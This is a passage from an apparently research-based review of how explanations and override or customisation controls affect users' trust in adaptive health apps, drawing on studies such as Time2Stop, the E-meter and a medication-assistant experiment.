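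Text with no information in it accounted for seven of the eight extra people who trusted the app, which leaves one for the content to explain. With groups of ten, those numbers could easily change in a repeat, but a study without a placebic group can't separate the effect of an explanation's content from the effect of receiving any explanation. This affects how to interpret most of the results above, since the code-review experiment compared its explanations with a bare verdict, and Woodcock and colleagues compared theirs with no explanation. Some of the gain in trust from any explanation may come from the app appearing to give reasons.

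Eiband and colleagues think placebic explanations can legitimately serve as placeholders until an app has enough data about a new user to give real ones, but they worry that companies could use them to deceive people. In the walking app, "We adjusted your goal because our algorithm analysed your data" might increase the walker's trust as much as the line about her sleep, though it gives her nothing to check.

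### When the details undermine confidence

Real information can also reduce people's confidence in a system. Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, tested this with the E-meter, a web page that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is. Users wrote at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience while a gauge moved between negative and positive. One version showed only the gauge, while a more transparent version also coloured each word by the mood the software associated with it. This explanation was faithful because the software worked by adding up scores for single words.

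In a first study with 12 students, the colours reassured people who had found the gauge confusing, including one who had suspected that its movements were fake. But another student, who thought she understood the system, became less sure that she did after seeing the details.

Springer and Whittaker then tested 41 people online. They measured how far the gauge had violated each person's expectations by taking the gap between the user's own rating of the writing's mood and the rating the user thought the E-meter had given. If v is that gap, their regression gives these predictions for how accurate people would judge the system to be:

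- gauge only: 6.99 − 1.74v
- gauge and coloured words: 5.59 − 0.68v

When the gauge matched the user's expectations exactly, the coloured words lowered perceived accuracy from about 7.0 to 5.6. When it was three points off, they raised perceived accuracy from about 1.8 to 3.5. The effect changed from negative to positive at a gap of about 1.3 points. Seeing how the software had reached its result reassured people who thought it was wrong, but showed people who thought it was right faults they would otherwise have missed. One person in the second group had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the software had counted "thrilled" as very positive.

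The regression predicts perceived accuracy, which may not match trust exactly. The sample was also small, and the results had no consequences for participants. But the pattern offers one reason why studies of explanation and trust disagree so much. The average effect across satisfied and surprised users can be positive, negative or near zero, depending on the proportion of each in the study.

It also suggests that a fall in confidence can be justified. The E-meter was wrong by about 16 points out of 100 on average, so users who saw its mistakes had good reason to doubt it more. Trust should also fall when the walking app's line about sleep reveals a bad reading. A company that judged explanations only by trust ratings would count that fall as harm and might remove the line.

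### What people do after an explanation

The best evidence on behaviour comes from a field study of phone overuse. In *Time2Stop*, Orzikulova, Yan and colleagues (2024) built an app that interrupts people when it predicts they are overusing their phones. Users choose which apps it monitors. When a user opens one of these, and every five minutes while it stays open, the phone sends data to a server about phone use, movement, location, social surroundings and time of day. A model trained on the user's earlier reports predicts whether this is overuse. If so, a pop-up asks the user to leave the app or type 12 random digits to continue. It also lets the user say whether the interruption was right, and the model retrains on these answers every night.

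The pop-up uses SHAP attributions to show icons for the three categories of data that contributed most, such as "location" or "app usage". Users can tap for slightly more detail, such as "time at frequent locations". Orzikulova and colleagues kept the icons general because, in an earlier study of a stress-management app, detailed explanations risked making the system seem less trustworthy, even though most users preferred them.

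The study lasted eight weeks, with interruptions in the last four. Each day, the app switched between four versions: prompts at random, prompts from a fixed model, prompts from a model that kept learning, and prompts from the same learning model with explanations. Comparing the last two isolates the effect of the explanations. The results cover 71 people aged 18 to 27, all of whom scored high on a phone-addiction scale.

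| Measure | Effect of adding explanations |
|---|---|
| Share of prompts that users marked as right | 54% higher (p < 0.05) |
| Share of prompts after which users left the app | 11% higher (p = 0.07) |
| Trust ratings at the end of the study | Higher, but a small effect (r = 0.16, p < 0.05) |
| Daily visits to the chosen apps | 91.7% of the earlier level with explanations, 89.8% without (not significant) |
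| Time spent in the chosen apps | 91.7% of the earlier level with explanations, 89.9% without (not significant) |

With explanations, people agreed with the prompts more often, trusted them a little more and may have followed them slightly more often. But they didn't cut down on their phone use any further, and their visits and time were slightly higher than without explanations.

Orzikulova and colleagues think the explanations pushed people to stop in the moment without making them reflect on their habits. In interviews, some participants said the icons made them think about why they were using their phones. Others found the icons too broad to be sure about, much as the pain-app users had found their texts too general, and one already knew about the overuse and didn't need a reason. In the final rankings, 45% of participants put the version with explanations first, and 43% put the same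 prompts without explanations first. However, 19% ranked the version with explanations third, compared with 8% for the version without.

The differences in visits and time could also be due to chance. Visits could rise even when people obey the prompts, because someone who leaves an app when prompted and returns 15 minutes later adds a visit. And because the versions changed daily, anything lasting that people learned from the explanations would also have affected the days without them, which would hide a benefit.

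The result in the first row of the table needs the most careful interpretation. Both versions used the same model, so the explanations changed users' opinions of its predictions, not their accuracy. Orzikulova and colleagues believe that the explanations helped people recognise real overuse, but the icons might equally have persuaded people to agree with prompts that were wrong. The study had no independent measure of overuse to distinguish between these possibilities. A placebic version with three icons picked at random would have helped here as well. If it had produced as much agreement as the real icons, better self-knowledge would be unlikely to be the reason.

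The possibility that explanations persuade users matters more in software that learns from their answers. Time2Stop trains its model on each answer as if it were correct about whether the person was overusing the phone. If an explanation persuades someone to accept a mistaken prompt, that prompt is counted as correct, and the model may send more like it.

These results don't show whether explanations keep people from abandoning an app. Of the 127 people who attended the introductory session, 49 dropped out, mostly for personal reasons or technical problems, and three because of privacy concerns. But every participant was due to receive explanations on some days, so there was no group without them for comparing dropout rates.

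### Users who don't ask for reasons

Some health app users say they don't need to know why an AI made a recommendation, as long as it seems reasonable. Ryan, Hogg and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 users aged 20 to 36 for *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, and several held this view. One said, "If the conclusion isn't outrageous and I think it's useful, I'll do it." Others pointed out that people often can't explain their own intuitions, and were willing to accept the same from software.

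These interviews date from August and September 2022, before ChatGPT got people used to asking software for its reasons, and all the participants volunteered through a Stanford research page. Their answers still fit the weak effects in the experiments. If users judge an app mainly by whether its advice looks sensible, a sentence about how it reached that advice won't change much.

Judging a system by its output works only when people can tell whether the output is reasonable. A walker can probably tell whether a step goal is reasonable, but few people could assess a diagnosis of temporal arteritis. The interviewees seemed aware of this. Several were more sceptical of AI advice about mental health because they thought mental health was harder to measure. One questioned suggestions about physical activity less, because physical health seemed "a lot more black and white".

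Many of the same people did want to know which data an app had used. One was content not to know how the AI made its decisions, but said that "at least knowing what is being considered" would bring some peace of mind. The walking app's line about sleep provides that information without describing the algorithm.

An explanation would do less to address another complaint from the interviews. The person who wanted to know what the app was considering also disliked having "too many orders", and said that having technology tell them what to do made them feel like a robot. This user wanted looking after one's health to be voluntary.

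## How override and customisation controls work

Override and customisation controls let users refuse an app's instructions without deleting it. Each control works at a different point in the adaptation cycle.

| Control | When it works | In the walking app |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the data | Before data come in | She stops the app from using her sleep to set goals. |
| Setting goals and limits | Before the rule produces a decision | She rules out any goal below 7,000. |
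| Changing the strength | As the rule produces a decision | She halves the cuts, so a poor night takes off 750 steps. |
| Confirming | Before the adjustment takes effect | The app proposes 6,500 and waits for her tap. |
| Undoing | After the adjustment | She puts the goal back to 8,000. |
| Pausing | Throughout the cycle, for a set time | She stops all adjustments during a week's holiday. |
| Switching to manual | Throughout the cycle, until she switches back | The goal changes only when she types a new one. |

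Confirming and undoing are overrides because each deals with one adjustment that the user can see. The other controls are customisation, and they require her to predict what the app will do. A limit on cuts to her goal still holds if the developer later makes the cuts bigger, but a setting that halves them then protects her less. Some automated insulin systems have similar strength controls that are temporary, called Boost and Ease-off. Switching off a data source removes useful information along with the errors. Without the wristband's data, the app would no longer lower her goal by mistake when the band slips, but it would also not lower it after a bad night's sleep.

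Software can still help users in manual mode. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) describes LookOut, a Microsoft assistant that read people's email and offered to schedule meetings. In manual mode, LookOut could display a red check mark whenever it would otherwise have acted, and users could hover over the icon to see what it would have done. Similarly, a walking app could show a user its proposals for two weeks before she decides whether to let it change her goal.

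### When to act without asking

In its automatic modes, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in the appointment. Horvitz designed it to choose among these options by expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability.

The same method works for a step goal. Let p be the probability that an adjustment is right. Compared with leaving the goal alone, a right adjustment gains b and a wrong one costs c. On average, acting gains

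pb − (1 − p)c

which is positive when

p > c/(b + c)

If wrongly lowering a user's goal does four times as much harm as rightly lowering it does good, the app should lower the goal only when it is more than 80% sure the change is right. If an undo button reduces the harm of a mistake until it equals the benefit of a correct change, the threshold drops to 50%.

An undo button therefore justifies acting on weaker evidence, so the user will see more wrong adjustments. Undo reduces the harm of a wrong adjustment only if she notices the mistake. If she misses half of them, the average harm of a wrong adjustment is 2.5 and the threshold for acting is about 71%. If nobody can reverse the adjustment, as with insulin already in the body, undo doesn't reduce the harm at all.

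The threshold also changes with the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold, and that failing to help is worse when she is in a hurry, which lowers it. LookOut came with default values, but users could enter their own or set the thresholds directly.

### When to ask

Asking has a cost too, because it interrupts the user. Call this cost a, and assume that she always answers correctly. Asking then gains pb − a, since the app makes the adjustment only when it is right but interrupts her either way. This is better than doing nothing when p is above a/b, and better than acting when p is below 1 − a/c. With b = 1 and a = 0.4, the app should do the following:

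| | No undo (c = 4) | Easy undo (c = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the goal alone | p below 0.4 | p below 0.4 |
| Ask | p from 0.4 to 0.9 | p from 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Change the goal without asking | p above 0.9 | p above 0.6 |

The app should ask the user in most uncertain cases if there is no undo, but if there is one, it should usually either act or do nothing. The range of cases in which it should ask shrinks as interruptions become more burdensome, and without an undo that range disappears when a reaches 0.8.

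Users don't always answer correctly. A tired walker, for example, may misjudge how tired she is. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) accounts for this in a model of a robot diagnosing its own failure, where some answers are wrong and others leave the robot to rely on its own diagnosis. With the cost of asking held fixed, a robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the expected cost is 5.4 if it asks and 7.0 if it acts without asking. A robot that is right 80% of the time should act, because the expected cost is 3.0 if it acts and 4.8 if it asks. As the cost of asking rises from 1 to 3 to 6, the accuracy below which the robot should ask falls from 82% to 59% to 24%. At a cost of 10, it should never ask.

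These calculations treat each decision separately, but an app that writes a four-week training plan makes many decisions that build on one another. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *When Should Users Check?*, using AI agents that carry out multi-step computer tasks. Checking only at the end can force the user to redo everything after an early mistake, while checking every step is tedious. The researchers calculated when checks would save the most time, then tested that schedule with 48 people. Tasks took 13.5% less time than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred the intermediate checks.

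All these rules also depend on the software accurately estimating how likely it is to be right. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on decisions such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking. In 66% of 304 comparisons, the models overestimated their own accuracy. Their caution also varied widely, as some would act with little more than a 50% chance of being right, while others would ask even when they were almost certain. Model size didn't predict how cautious a model was.

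Overconfidence could lead the walking app to act when it should ask. If the app has no undo and is 95% sure of adjustments that are right only 75% of the time, it would act without asking and lose 0.25 on average, whereas asking would gain 0.35. Developers can reduce such errors. GPT-5-mini went from making the better choice 65% of the time to 87% when the researchers told it the relative penalties and let it reason for longer. A smaller model trained to do the calculation explicitly was almost always right when given an accurate estimate of its chances.

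### What the software does with an override

Suppose the walking app adds a 15-minute walk one evening because the user is 1,500 steps short of her goal. She has had an exhausting day and refuses. The software can cancel only that walk, store a rule for future suggestions, or retrain its model.

If the software applies a user's refusal only once, it cancels that evening's walk and changes nothing else. This works if she refused because of a bad day, but if she dislikes all evening walks, she will have to refuse again every evening.

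If the app stores a rule such as "no evening walks", she doesn't have to repeat herself. The dashboard by Santilli and colleagues does this by treating a dislike as a fixed constraint. The risk is that the app treats how she felt on one tired evening as a lasting preference. She might have enjoyed a walk on a mild evening in June, but the app never suggests one, and she has no reason to suspect that a rule is responsible.

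Language models are especially prone to applying stored preferences too widely. In *PairPref*, Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) gave eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, a user's preference and the same request in two situations, only one of which suited the preference. When the models wrote their own answers, they followed the preference in both situations in 71% to 92% of the pairs. For example, one user drank only hand-poured coffee but had just enough credit for the self-serve urn. Claude advised skipping the urn and going to another shop later. A stricter prompt didn't solve the problem. The users in these tests did hold the stated preferences, whereas a rule based on one tired evening might not reflect a real preference.

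A model may also fail to use what it has stored. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested whether AI assistants could learn from a user's reactions when to ask, confirm or act. Four simulated users each had 99 sessions over four months of simulated time, and some of their preferences differed between work and home or changed along the way. Assistants that searched past conversations for relevant evidence did no better than assistants with no memory. Keeping notes in files improved accuracy, but the assistants then applied preferences in the wrong contexts. Real users may express their preferences more or less clearly than simulated ones.

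The third option is to retrain the model with the refusal added as one more example. A single example usually changes little, so a refusal made only because she was tired does limited harm, but a deliberate refusal can also seem to have no effect. The model may also generalise wrongly, because the refusal doesn't show whether she objected to the evening, the rain or the length of the walk.

Later behaviour can also cancel out an override. Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) found this in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, using scripted accounts on TikTok. In one test, cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them, 16% for accounts that skipped them and 4.75% for accounts that marked them "Not Interested". But when accounts that had marked a topic "Not Interested" began watching it again, it returned in 5 of 15 runs across cooking, fitness and sports betting,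 compared with 11 of 15 for accounts that had only skipped it.

This may not be a fault. Someone who starts watching again may have changed their mind, or may be slipping back into a habit they wanted to break. The walking app would face the same problem if the user restored her goal to 8,000 steps after every poor night but then walked only 6,400. A model trained on her step counts might start lowering the goal again, giving those counts more weight than the goal she chose.

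### Finding out what a refusal means

The simplest way to find out why a user refused a suggestion is to ask. *Real-World Receptivity to Adaptive Mental Health Interventions* (Sahu, Sneh and colleagues, 2025) tested an app that suggested short activities, such as neck rolls or calling a loved one, to 70 students over two weeks. They could answer "Yes", "No" or "Yes, but not feasible right now". The third answer distinguishes suggestions that came at a bad time from those the student didn't want. The walking app could make the same distinction with buttons labelled "Not tonight" and "No evening walks". The students only said whether they were willing to do each activity, so the study can't show whether they would have done it.

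The students' app learned from these answers by *Thompson sampling*, a method that keeps trying options whose success rates are still uncertain. In its standard form, the software keeps a range of plausible success rates for each suggestion, draws a random value from each range and picks the suggestion with the highest value. Repeated refusals gradually make a suggestion rare but don't ban it. For example, if a user has refused evening walks once and accepted morning walks once, the software will still choose the evening walk one time in six. After ten refusals, it will choose the evening walk about one time in 78.

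Software can also wait for repetition before it changes its behaviour. *Vision* (2026) suggests that a home assistant could just offer to adjust the lights the first time, then adjust them by itself once it has repeatedly seen what the user prefers in that situation. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) recommends treating short bursts of behaviour as temporary unless later evidence supports them. Such bursts made up 1% of the 1,554 patterns in its data on users' interests, but the analysis covered sustained patterns, so it probably undercounts one-off reactions.

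An override may show how strongly a user objects to a setting, as well as that they object. *Heating in human-HVAC interaction for smart homes* (2026) calls user control "a diagnostic channel through which discrepancies become visible". *Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* (Kane and Sharma, 2019) modelled data from 27,764 smart thermostats. People who changed the temperature by 2°F did so after about 30 minutes on average, compared with about 15 minutes for those who changed it by 8°F. Larger and faster overrides probably reflect greater discomfort. A walker who immediately changes a step goal of 6,500 back to 8,000 may likewise object more strongly than one who raises it to 6,800 at lunchtime, although the first walker may just have looked at her phone sooner.

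### Safety limits

A limit that the user sets should be absolute. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) proposes that software weigh the benefits of an action against downsides such as interruptions, questions, mistakes and lost privacy, but argues that a lack of permission can't be just another downside to weigh. If the walking app gave breaking the 7,000-step floor a penalty of 3, a predicted benefit of 4 would be enough for it to override the user's decision.

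Some limits should also apply to the user. An app for people recovering from heart surgery might let them lower a clinic's step goal but not raise it. The diabetes app that closes off less urgent sections during low blood sugar goes further by removing options when the user may be least able to choose well. If the sensor is wrong, the user loses those sections for no reason and can't restore them. A restriction that users can't override therefore needs stronger evidence than an adjustment they can undo.

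A company could also enforce a limit secretly. In *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025) imagine a platform that ignores requests from a user with an eating disorder to see more dieting videos. They think this deception could be justified in rare cases, if the user would approve of it as a way to protect their health. Open refusal seems better in most health apps, because users can object if the software has misjudged them, though it might also send them to another app with no such protection.

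### Effort and misunderstanding

Controls take effort to use, and few people want to make every adaptation themselves. Wang and colleagues surveyed 90 people with chronic diseases and found that 54% wanted semi-automatic adaptation, 38% automatic and 8% manual. One participant in their interviews and focus groups didn't want to "go through all those settings again" after choosing them once. But another, who was sometimes too lazy to log blood sugar, feared that if the choice were left to the app, it would hide this important function because it was rarely used.

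Many people also don't use the controls they are given. When Hsu and colleagues gave people a slider for filtering a Twitter feed, only about 30% used it during a one-minute session. In follow-up experiments with regular Twitter users viewing their own feeds, more than 60% did. TikTok's "Not Interested" button is hard to find because users have to open the Share menu or press and hold on a video. If most walkers never open the settings, they will be using the app's defaults.

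People who do change a setting may misunderstand it. Hsu and colleagues cite research on a Facebook setting that turned off adverts chosen with partners' data. Some users wrongly believed it would also stop Facebook's own tracking. In another study they cite, people with more detailed control over what they shared chose to share more. A walker could make a similar mistake by turning off "use sleep to set goals" and assuming her wristband had stopped recording her sleep. The setting should show what it leaves on as well as what it turns off.

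### Controls that do little or nothing

Some controls have so little effect that users can hardly tell whether they work. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* analysed data from 22,722 volunteers who used YouTube. "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations, and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, according to Engadget. The "dislike" button prevented 12% and "not interested" 11%. Many users resorted to trial and error.

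A control might make people feel better even if it has no effect. In *The illusion of control* (2018), people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They also often blamed themselves when the results weren't what they expected. In a health app, someone who moves a strength slider that does nothing and still gets the wrong goals might conclude she set it badly.

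Hsu and colleagues repeated the test with 762 US adults and found much less benefit. Some participants got a slider that filtered posts by popularity, some got one that secretly showed a random selection, and the rest got none. The 2018 experiment had found a gain of about 1 point on a seven-point satisfaction scale, but this time the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points. Using the random slider increased the estimated chance of feeling in control from 8% to 12%, but people who had a slider and didn't use it were no more satisfied. One possible reason for the larger effect in 2018 is that the feed showed only ten posts at a time, so even a random slider had the real benefit of letting people see more posts.

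Research on choice in general also suggests that people are hard to fool in this way. *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?* (Klusowski, Small and Simmons, 2021) reports 17 experiments with 10,825 participants. Having a choice rarely made people feel more likely to get what they wanted unless it improved their chances.

A fake control in a health app could also do direct harm if the software relies on it to correct mistakes. Suppose the walking app estimates a 60% chance that an adjustment is right and can't prompt the user to check. With a working undo button, making the adjustment gains 0.2 on average. If the button does nothing, a mistake loses 4 instead of 1, and the same adjustment loses 1 on average.

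## Do controls raise trust and reduce resistance?

People prefer health software they can correct, and in forecasting experiments they were more willing to use an algorithm when they could change its answers. Whether control also increases trust is less certain. In the main experiment on health software, participants trusted a version with an undo button slightly more than one without, but the two versions also differed in another way.

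### Three versions of a medication assistant

You and Zhou compared the three versions of the medication assistant described earlier: confirmation before recording, automatic recording with an undo button, and full automation. The 32 people in the main comparison tried all three in one session, in varying order. With each version they took a medicine on time, responded late to a reminder, and used the wrong container, which set off a warning. The containers were empty or held placebos. They filled in a questionnaire after each version and compared all three at the end. The first two rows of the table cover the 27 people who answered every item on the questionnaire scales, and the other rows cover all 32. Ratings run from 1 to 5.

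| Measure | Confirmation | Undo | Fully automatic | Significant differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 | Undo above automatic (p = 0.004) |
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 | Confirmation (p = 0.006) and undo (p = 0.003) above automatic |
| Transparency | 4.25 | 4.00 | 3.22 | Confirmation (p < 0.001) and undo (p = 0.002) above automatic |
| Satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 | Confirmation (p = 0.003) and undo (p < 0.001) above automatic |
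| Interruption (higher is worse) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 | Undo above automatic (p = 0.001) |
| People who ranked it first | 12 | 17 | 3 | Confirmation (p = 0.014) and undo (p < 0.001) preferred to automatic |

The p-values are adjusted for the number of comparisons. You and Zhou also report Kendall's W, which measures how much participants agreed when ranking the versions, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). It was 0.44 for satisfaction and 0.31 for transparency, but only 0.14 for trust. So participants broadly agreed that they liked full automation least, but agreed much less about which version they trusted.

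The undo version had the highest average scores for trust, autonomy and satisfaction, but You and Zhou found no significant difference between it and the confirmation version on any measure. Of the 29 people who ranked one of these two versions first, 17 chose one and 12 chose the other. A split at least this uneven would occur about 46% of the time if each person had chosen by tossing a coin. The experiment shows that most people wanted some way to check or correct the record, but it was too small to show whether they would rather do so before or after the software acts.

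Full automation did best only on interruption, and that wasn't enough to make people prefer it. Average interruption was slightly higher with undo than with confirmation, even though undo requires less work from the user. Three short laboratory tasks probably understate the burden of confirming. Someone who takes four medicines a day would have to approve more than a hundred records a month.

### What changed besides the undo button

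The lower trust in full automation may be due to how the process started rather than to the missing undo button. The fully automatic version started by itself, whereas users of the undo version decided when to begin. Some people may be happy for software to record a pill without asking if they started the process. A fourth version that started by itself but kept the undo button would separate the two explanations. It would also be a more realistic product, since a forgetful user may need the software to start by itself and still want to correct it.

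The trust scale's item about double-checking the output also complicates the results. The published scores match the item averages only if people who said they would double-check got a higher trust score for it. Without this item, the averages would be roughly 3.8 for confirmation, 4.0 for undo and 3.7 for full automation, so the order would stay the same and the gap between undo and full automation would grow slightly.

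The item "I felt comfortable relying on the system," from a different scale, is closer to trust as a willingness to depend on the software. Its average score was 3.54 for confirmation, 4.07 for undo and 3.33 for full automation. Across that whole scale, which covers confidence and comfort, You and Zhou again found a significant difference only between undo and full automation (p < 0.001). One participant wrote, "Undo option made me comfortable using automation."

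It makes sense for people to be more comfortable relying on the assistant if undo makes its mistakes easier to fix. For the same reason, an undo button lowers the threshold for acting without asking. But it isn't a reason to think the assistant makes fewer mistakes. All three versions used the same recognition process, yet agreement with "I trust the system to identify medications accurately" averaged 4.00 for undo and 3.52 for full automation. You and Zhou didn't test this item separately, so the difference may be due to chance. If it is real, the undo button changed how accurate people thought the software was, and at least one group's ratings didn't match its actual accuracy.

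The researchers didn't vary whether the assistant was right, so the experiment can't show whether people would have noticed a wrong record and reversed it. It also provides little evidence about resistance. You and Zhou relied on questionnaires, interviews and observers' notes, and they recommend that future studies add logs of what people do. The preference rankings come closest to measuring resistance, but people who ranked a version last wouldn't necessarily stop using it.

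### Control and the feeling of transparency

Participants rated transparency about a point lower under full automation, although all versions gave the same feedback. They found the feedback about equally clear, with average ratings of 3.89 for confirmation, 3.86 for undo and 4.00 for full automation.

A control can also provide information. Users have to look at a record before approving it, and an undo button reminds them that the software has just done something. If the walking app displayed "Lower today's goal to 6,500?", the walker would learn about the change even if the app gave no reason. A study that compared this question with a silent adjustment would therefore test control and notification together.

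The other possibility is that people who dislike a version mark it down on everything. Some answers about control suggest this. Agreement with "I can confirm decisions before they are executed" was higher for the undo version (4.21) than for the confirmation version (3.96), although only the second had a confirmation step. Some participants may have thought of undo as a kind of confirmation. But the fully automatic version, which had no routine undo, still averaged 3.04 for "I can undo or override system actions easily", almost exactly the midpoint. Perceived control evidently matches actual control only loosely, so designers can't take a high score as proof that users know what the buttons do.

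### Matching the control to the task

You and Zhou recommend choosing the control according to how routine a task is and how much harm a mistake could do.

| | Minor consequences | Serious consequences |
|---|---|---|
| **Routine task** | Automate with clear feedback | Automate with immediate undo or review |
| **Rare task** | Automate with review or explanation | Require explicit confirmation before acting |

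On this scheme, software could send a simple reminder by itself, record a dose with an undo button, and change a prescription only after the user agrees. This is sensible, but it is the reasoning behind the experiment, not a finding. Participants rated each version once, after all three tasks, so the study has no trust scores for individual tasks. The tasks also always came in the same order, and none was both rare and minor.

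The closest evidence comes from a question about which actions the software should automate and which it should confirm. Reminders were the most popular choice for full automation, with 25 votes, and warnings about an incorrect dose were the most popular for confirmation, with 20. Votes on routine logging, which the three versions handled differently, were evenly split, with 18 for each option. An undo button might be a good compromise, or it might be better to let each person choose.

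The scheme also leaves out reversibility and urgency, which You and Zhou mention elsewhere in their paper. A user can delete a false record of a pill, but she can't undo a second dose she took because the first wasn't recorded. Waiting for confirmation is safe only if the task can be delayed. If a task is rare, serious and urgent, the person who has to confirm may be asleep or confused, so the software needs a rule for what to do when nobody answers.

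### Older adults who wanted full automation

You and Zhou also interviewed 11 older adults, whose preferences were quite different from those in the survey. Five preferred full automation, three undo and three confirmation. Only three of the 32 people in the main comparison had ranked full automation first, so at least two of these five interviewees either weren't among the 32 or answered differently in the survey.

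Several people who preferred full automation had practical reasons. One found repeated confirmations and a small screen difficult, and another valued having fewer buttons to press and less to remember. A confirmation step meant to protect users could make the software harder to use for people with poor memory, weak eyesight or a hand tremor, who might fail to complete it.

Yet most of these five still wanted final approval over some decisions. One wanted to confirm prescription changes and data sharing, another possible mix-ups between medicines, and a third wanted final authority over dosage changes and online payments. They were willing to give up control of the record, the only control the experiment varied, but wanted to keep control where a mistake could hurt them. Another was uneasy when the assistant didn't clearly repeat what it had recorded. Spoken feedback might help that person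 more than a button.

The three who preferred undo saw the software as a second check. One called it an electronic checker and worried that triggering it accidentally would create a false record. Another feared leaving medication safety to software.

All three interviewees who preferred confirmation were worried about their data. They objected to continuous monitoring, automatic uploads and not knowing where the records went, and one said that connected recording caused anxiety. Confirmation was the closest option offered, but it doesn't address this complaint, because a record the user has approved can still go to a company's server. You and Zhou suggest local storage and a physical switch that takes the device offline. Eleven interviews can't show how common these views are, but they show that people who ask for "more control" can want quite different things.

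### Letting people change an algorithm's answer

Better evidence on behaviour comes from research on *algorithm aversion*, people's reluctance to use an algorithm after learning that it makes mistakes, even when it makes fewer than they do. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three studies in which people were rewarded for accurate forecasts. Participants chose between their own forecasts and those of an imperfect algorithm built by experts. They were considerably more likely to choose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. This held in all three studies even when they could make only very small changes.

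The improvement in accuracy wasn't guaranteed, because people can make a good forecast worse by changing it. A limit on the changes keeps that damage small. Let A be the algorithm's average error and H the average error of people's own forecasts. Suppose a share s₀ of people use the algorithm when they can't change it, and a larger share s₁ use it when they can move each forecast by up to m. In the worst case, every change adds m to the error. Allowing changes still reduces the average error if

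(s₁ − s₀)(H − A) > s₁m

The left side is the accuracy gained from people who switch to the better forecasts, and the right side is the most that the changes could reduce accuracy. Suppose that the algorithm is off by 15 points on average and people by 20, and that allowing changes raises the share who use the algorithm from 40% to 70%. The gain is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points and the largest possible loss is 0.7m, so any limit up to about 2.1 points must improve the average. A looser limit may also improve it, since people won't always change forecasts in the wrong direction.

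The walking app could copy this by letting the walker move her new goal by up to 500 steps. If she would otherwise switch off the adjustments, a goal of 7,000 on a tired day is probably better than one of 8,000. Her choice would actually change the goal, unlike the random slider in the experiment by Hsu and colleagues, which did little for people's sense of control.

The comparison has limits. The participants had every reason to want the correct forecast, whereas a step goal depends partly on what the walker wants, so she may change it without thinking the app has made an error. Choosing the algorithm clearly shows reliance on it, but doesn't necessarily reflect greater trust in it, because a person might choose it trusting herself to fix its mistakes.

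Researchers have also proposed forms of control other than changing the output. The main remedies for algorithm aversion listed in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) include letting people change the output, letting them choose how developers train the algorithm, and presenting the algorithm as one that considers individual characteristics, though the last gives people no control.

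Choosing the settings in advance may also reduce overrides later. *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* (2024) describes earlier research on business forecasting, which found that people who could choose and set up the statistical model were more satisfied and could end up making fewer changes to its forecasts. They didn't always choose the best model, but they were often good at avoiding the worst. In the walking app, someone who had chosen how much a poor night should lower her goal might be less inclined to reverse the cut. That would reduce resistance, but it would help her only if the adjustments she leaves alone are right. Having just set up the rule, she may also be slow to question it when the wristband slips.

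### What app reviewers mention

Reviews of commercial apps give some idea of what people care about outside experiments. In *Inconsistent Performance*, Mohajeri and Cheng (2022) analysed 120 reviews of six Android apps that learn from their users, including Google Fit, the meditation app Headspace and WebMD's symptom checker. Each app had more than 10 million installs, and the researchers took the 20 reviews per app that Google Play listed as most relevant.

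| Subject | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53 |
| Being able to change the plan or settings | 38 |
| Ease of entering data | 33 |
| Whether the app improved their health | 20 |
| Transparency and clarity | 13 |
| The app adapting by itself | 9 |

Less common subjects, such as response time, had six mentions or fewer. Reviewers mentioned control about three times as often as transparency, and about four times as often as the app's own adaptations. Mohajeri and Cheng suggest that users may prefer direct control to full automation. They also suggest that users rarely mention automatic changes in reviews because the changes are often so smooth that users don't notice them.

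The categories are too broad to support a close comparison between explanations and controls. The control category includes a review from a Headspace user who liked choosing how long a session lasts, which has little to do with overruling an algorithm. It also includes complaints that an app didn't suit the user's needs, which a better algorithm might have resolved without new settings. The "transparency and clarity" category covers easy-to-read charts as well as how the algorithm works. The counts mix praise with complaints, and they don't show how any feature affected reviewers' trust or whether they kept using the app.

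The count for accuracy is harder to explain away. Mohajeri and Cheng identify four subjects related to trust: accuracy, health benefits, scientific reliability and transparency. The first three, which concern whether the app works and has sound backing, account for 79 of the 92 mentions. One Google Fit user complained, "I just lost 90 minutes of logging because it wouldn't count my steps." An undo button wouldn't recover those steps. The user could type them in if the app allowed it, but effort is the third most common subject in the table, and one reviewer found it "too cumbersome to actually track food every day". Control can make up for inaccurate software only as long as users are willing to correct its errors.

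### When a clinician holds the override

Recent polls seem to show that an override makes people more comfortable with medical AI. In a November 2026 Gallup poll, over half of US adults were comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). Only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable with such decisions, about 20 points below the share of patients who were (Yesil, 2026, *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect*).

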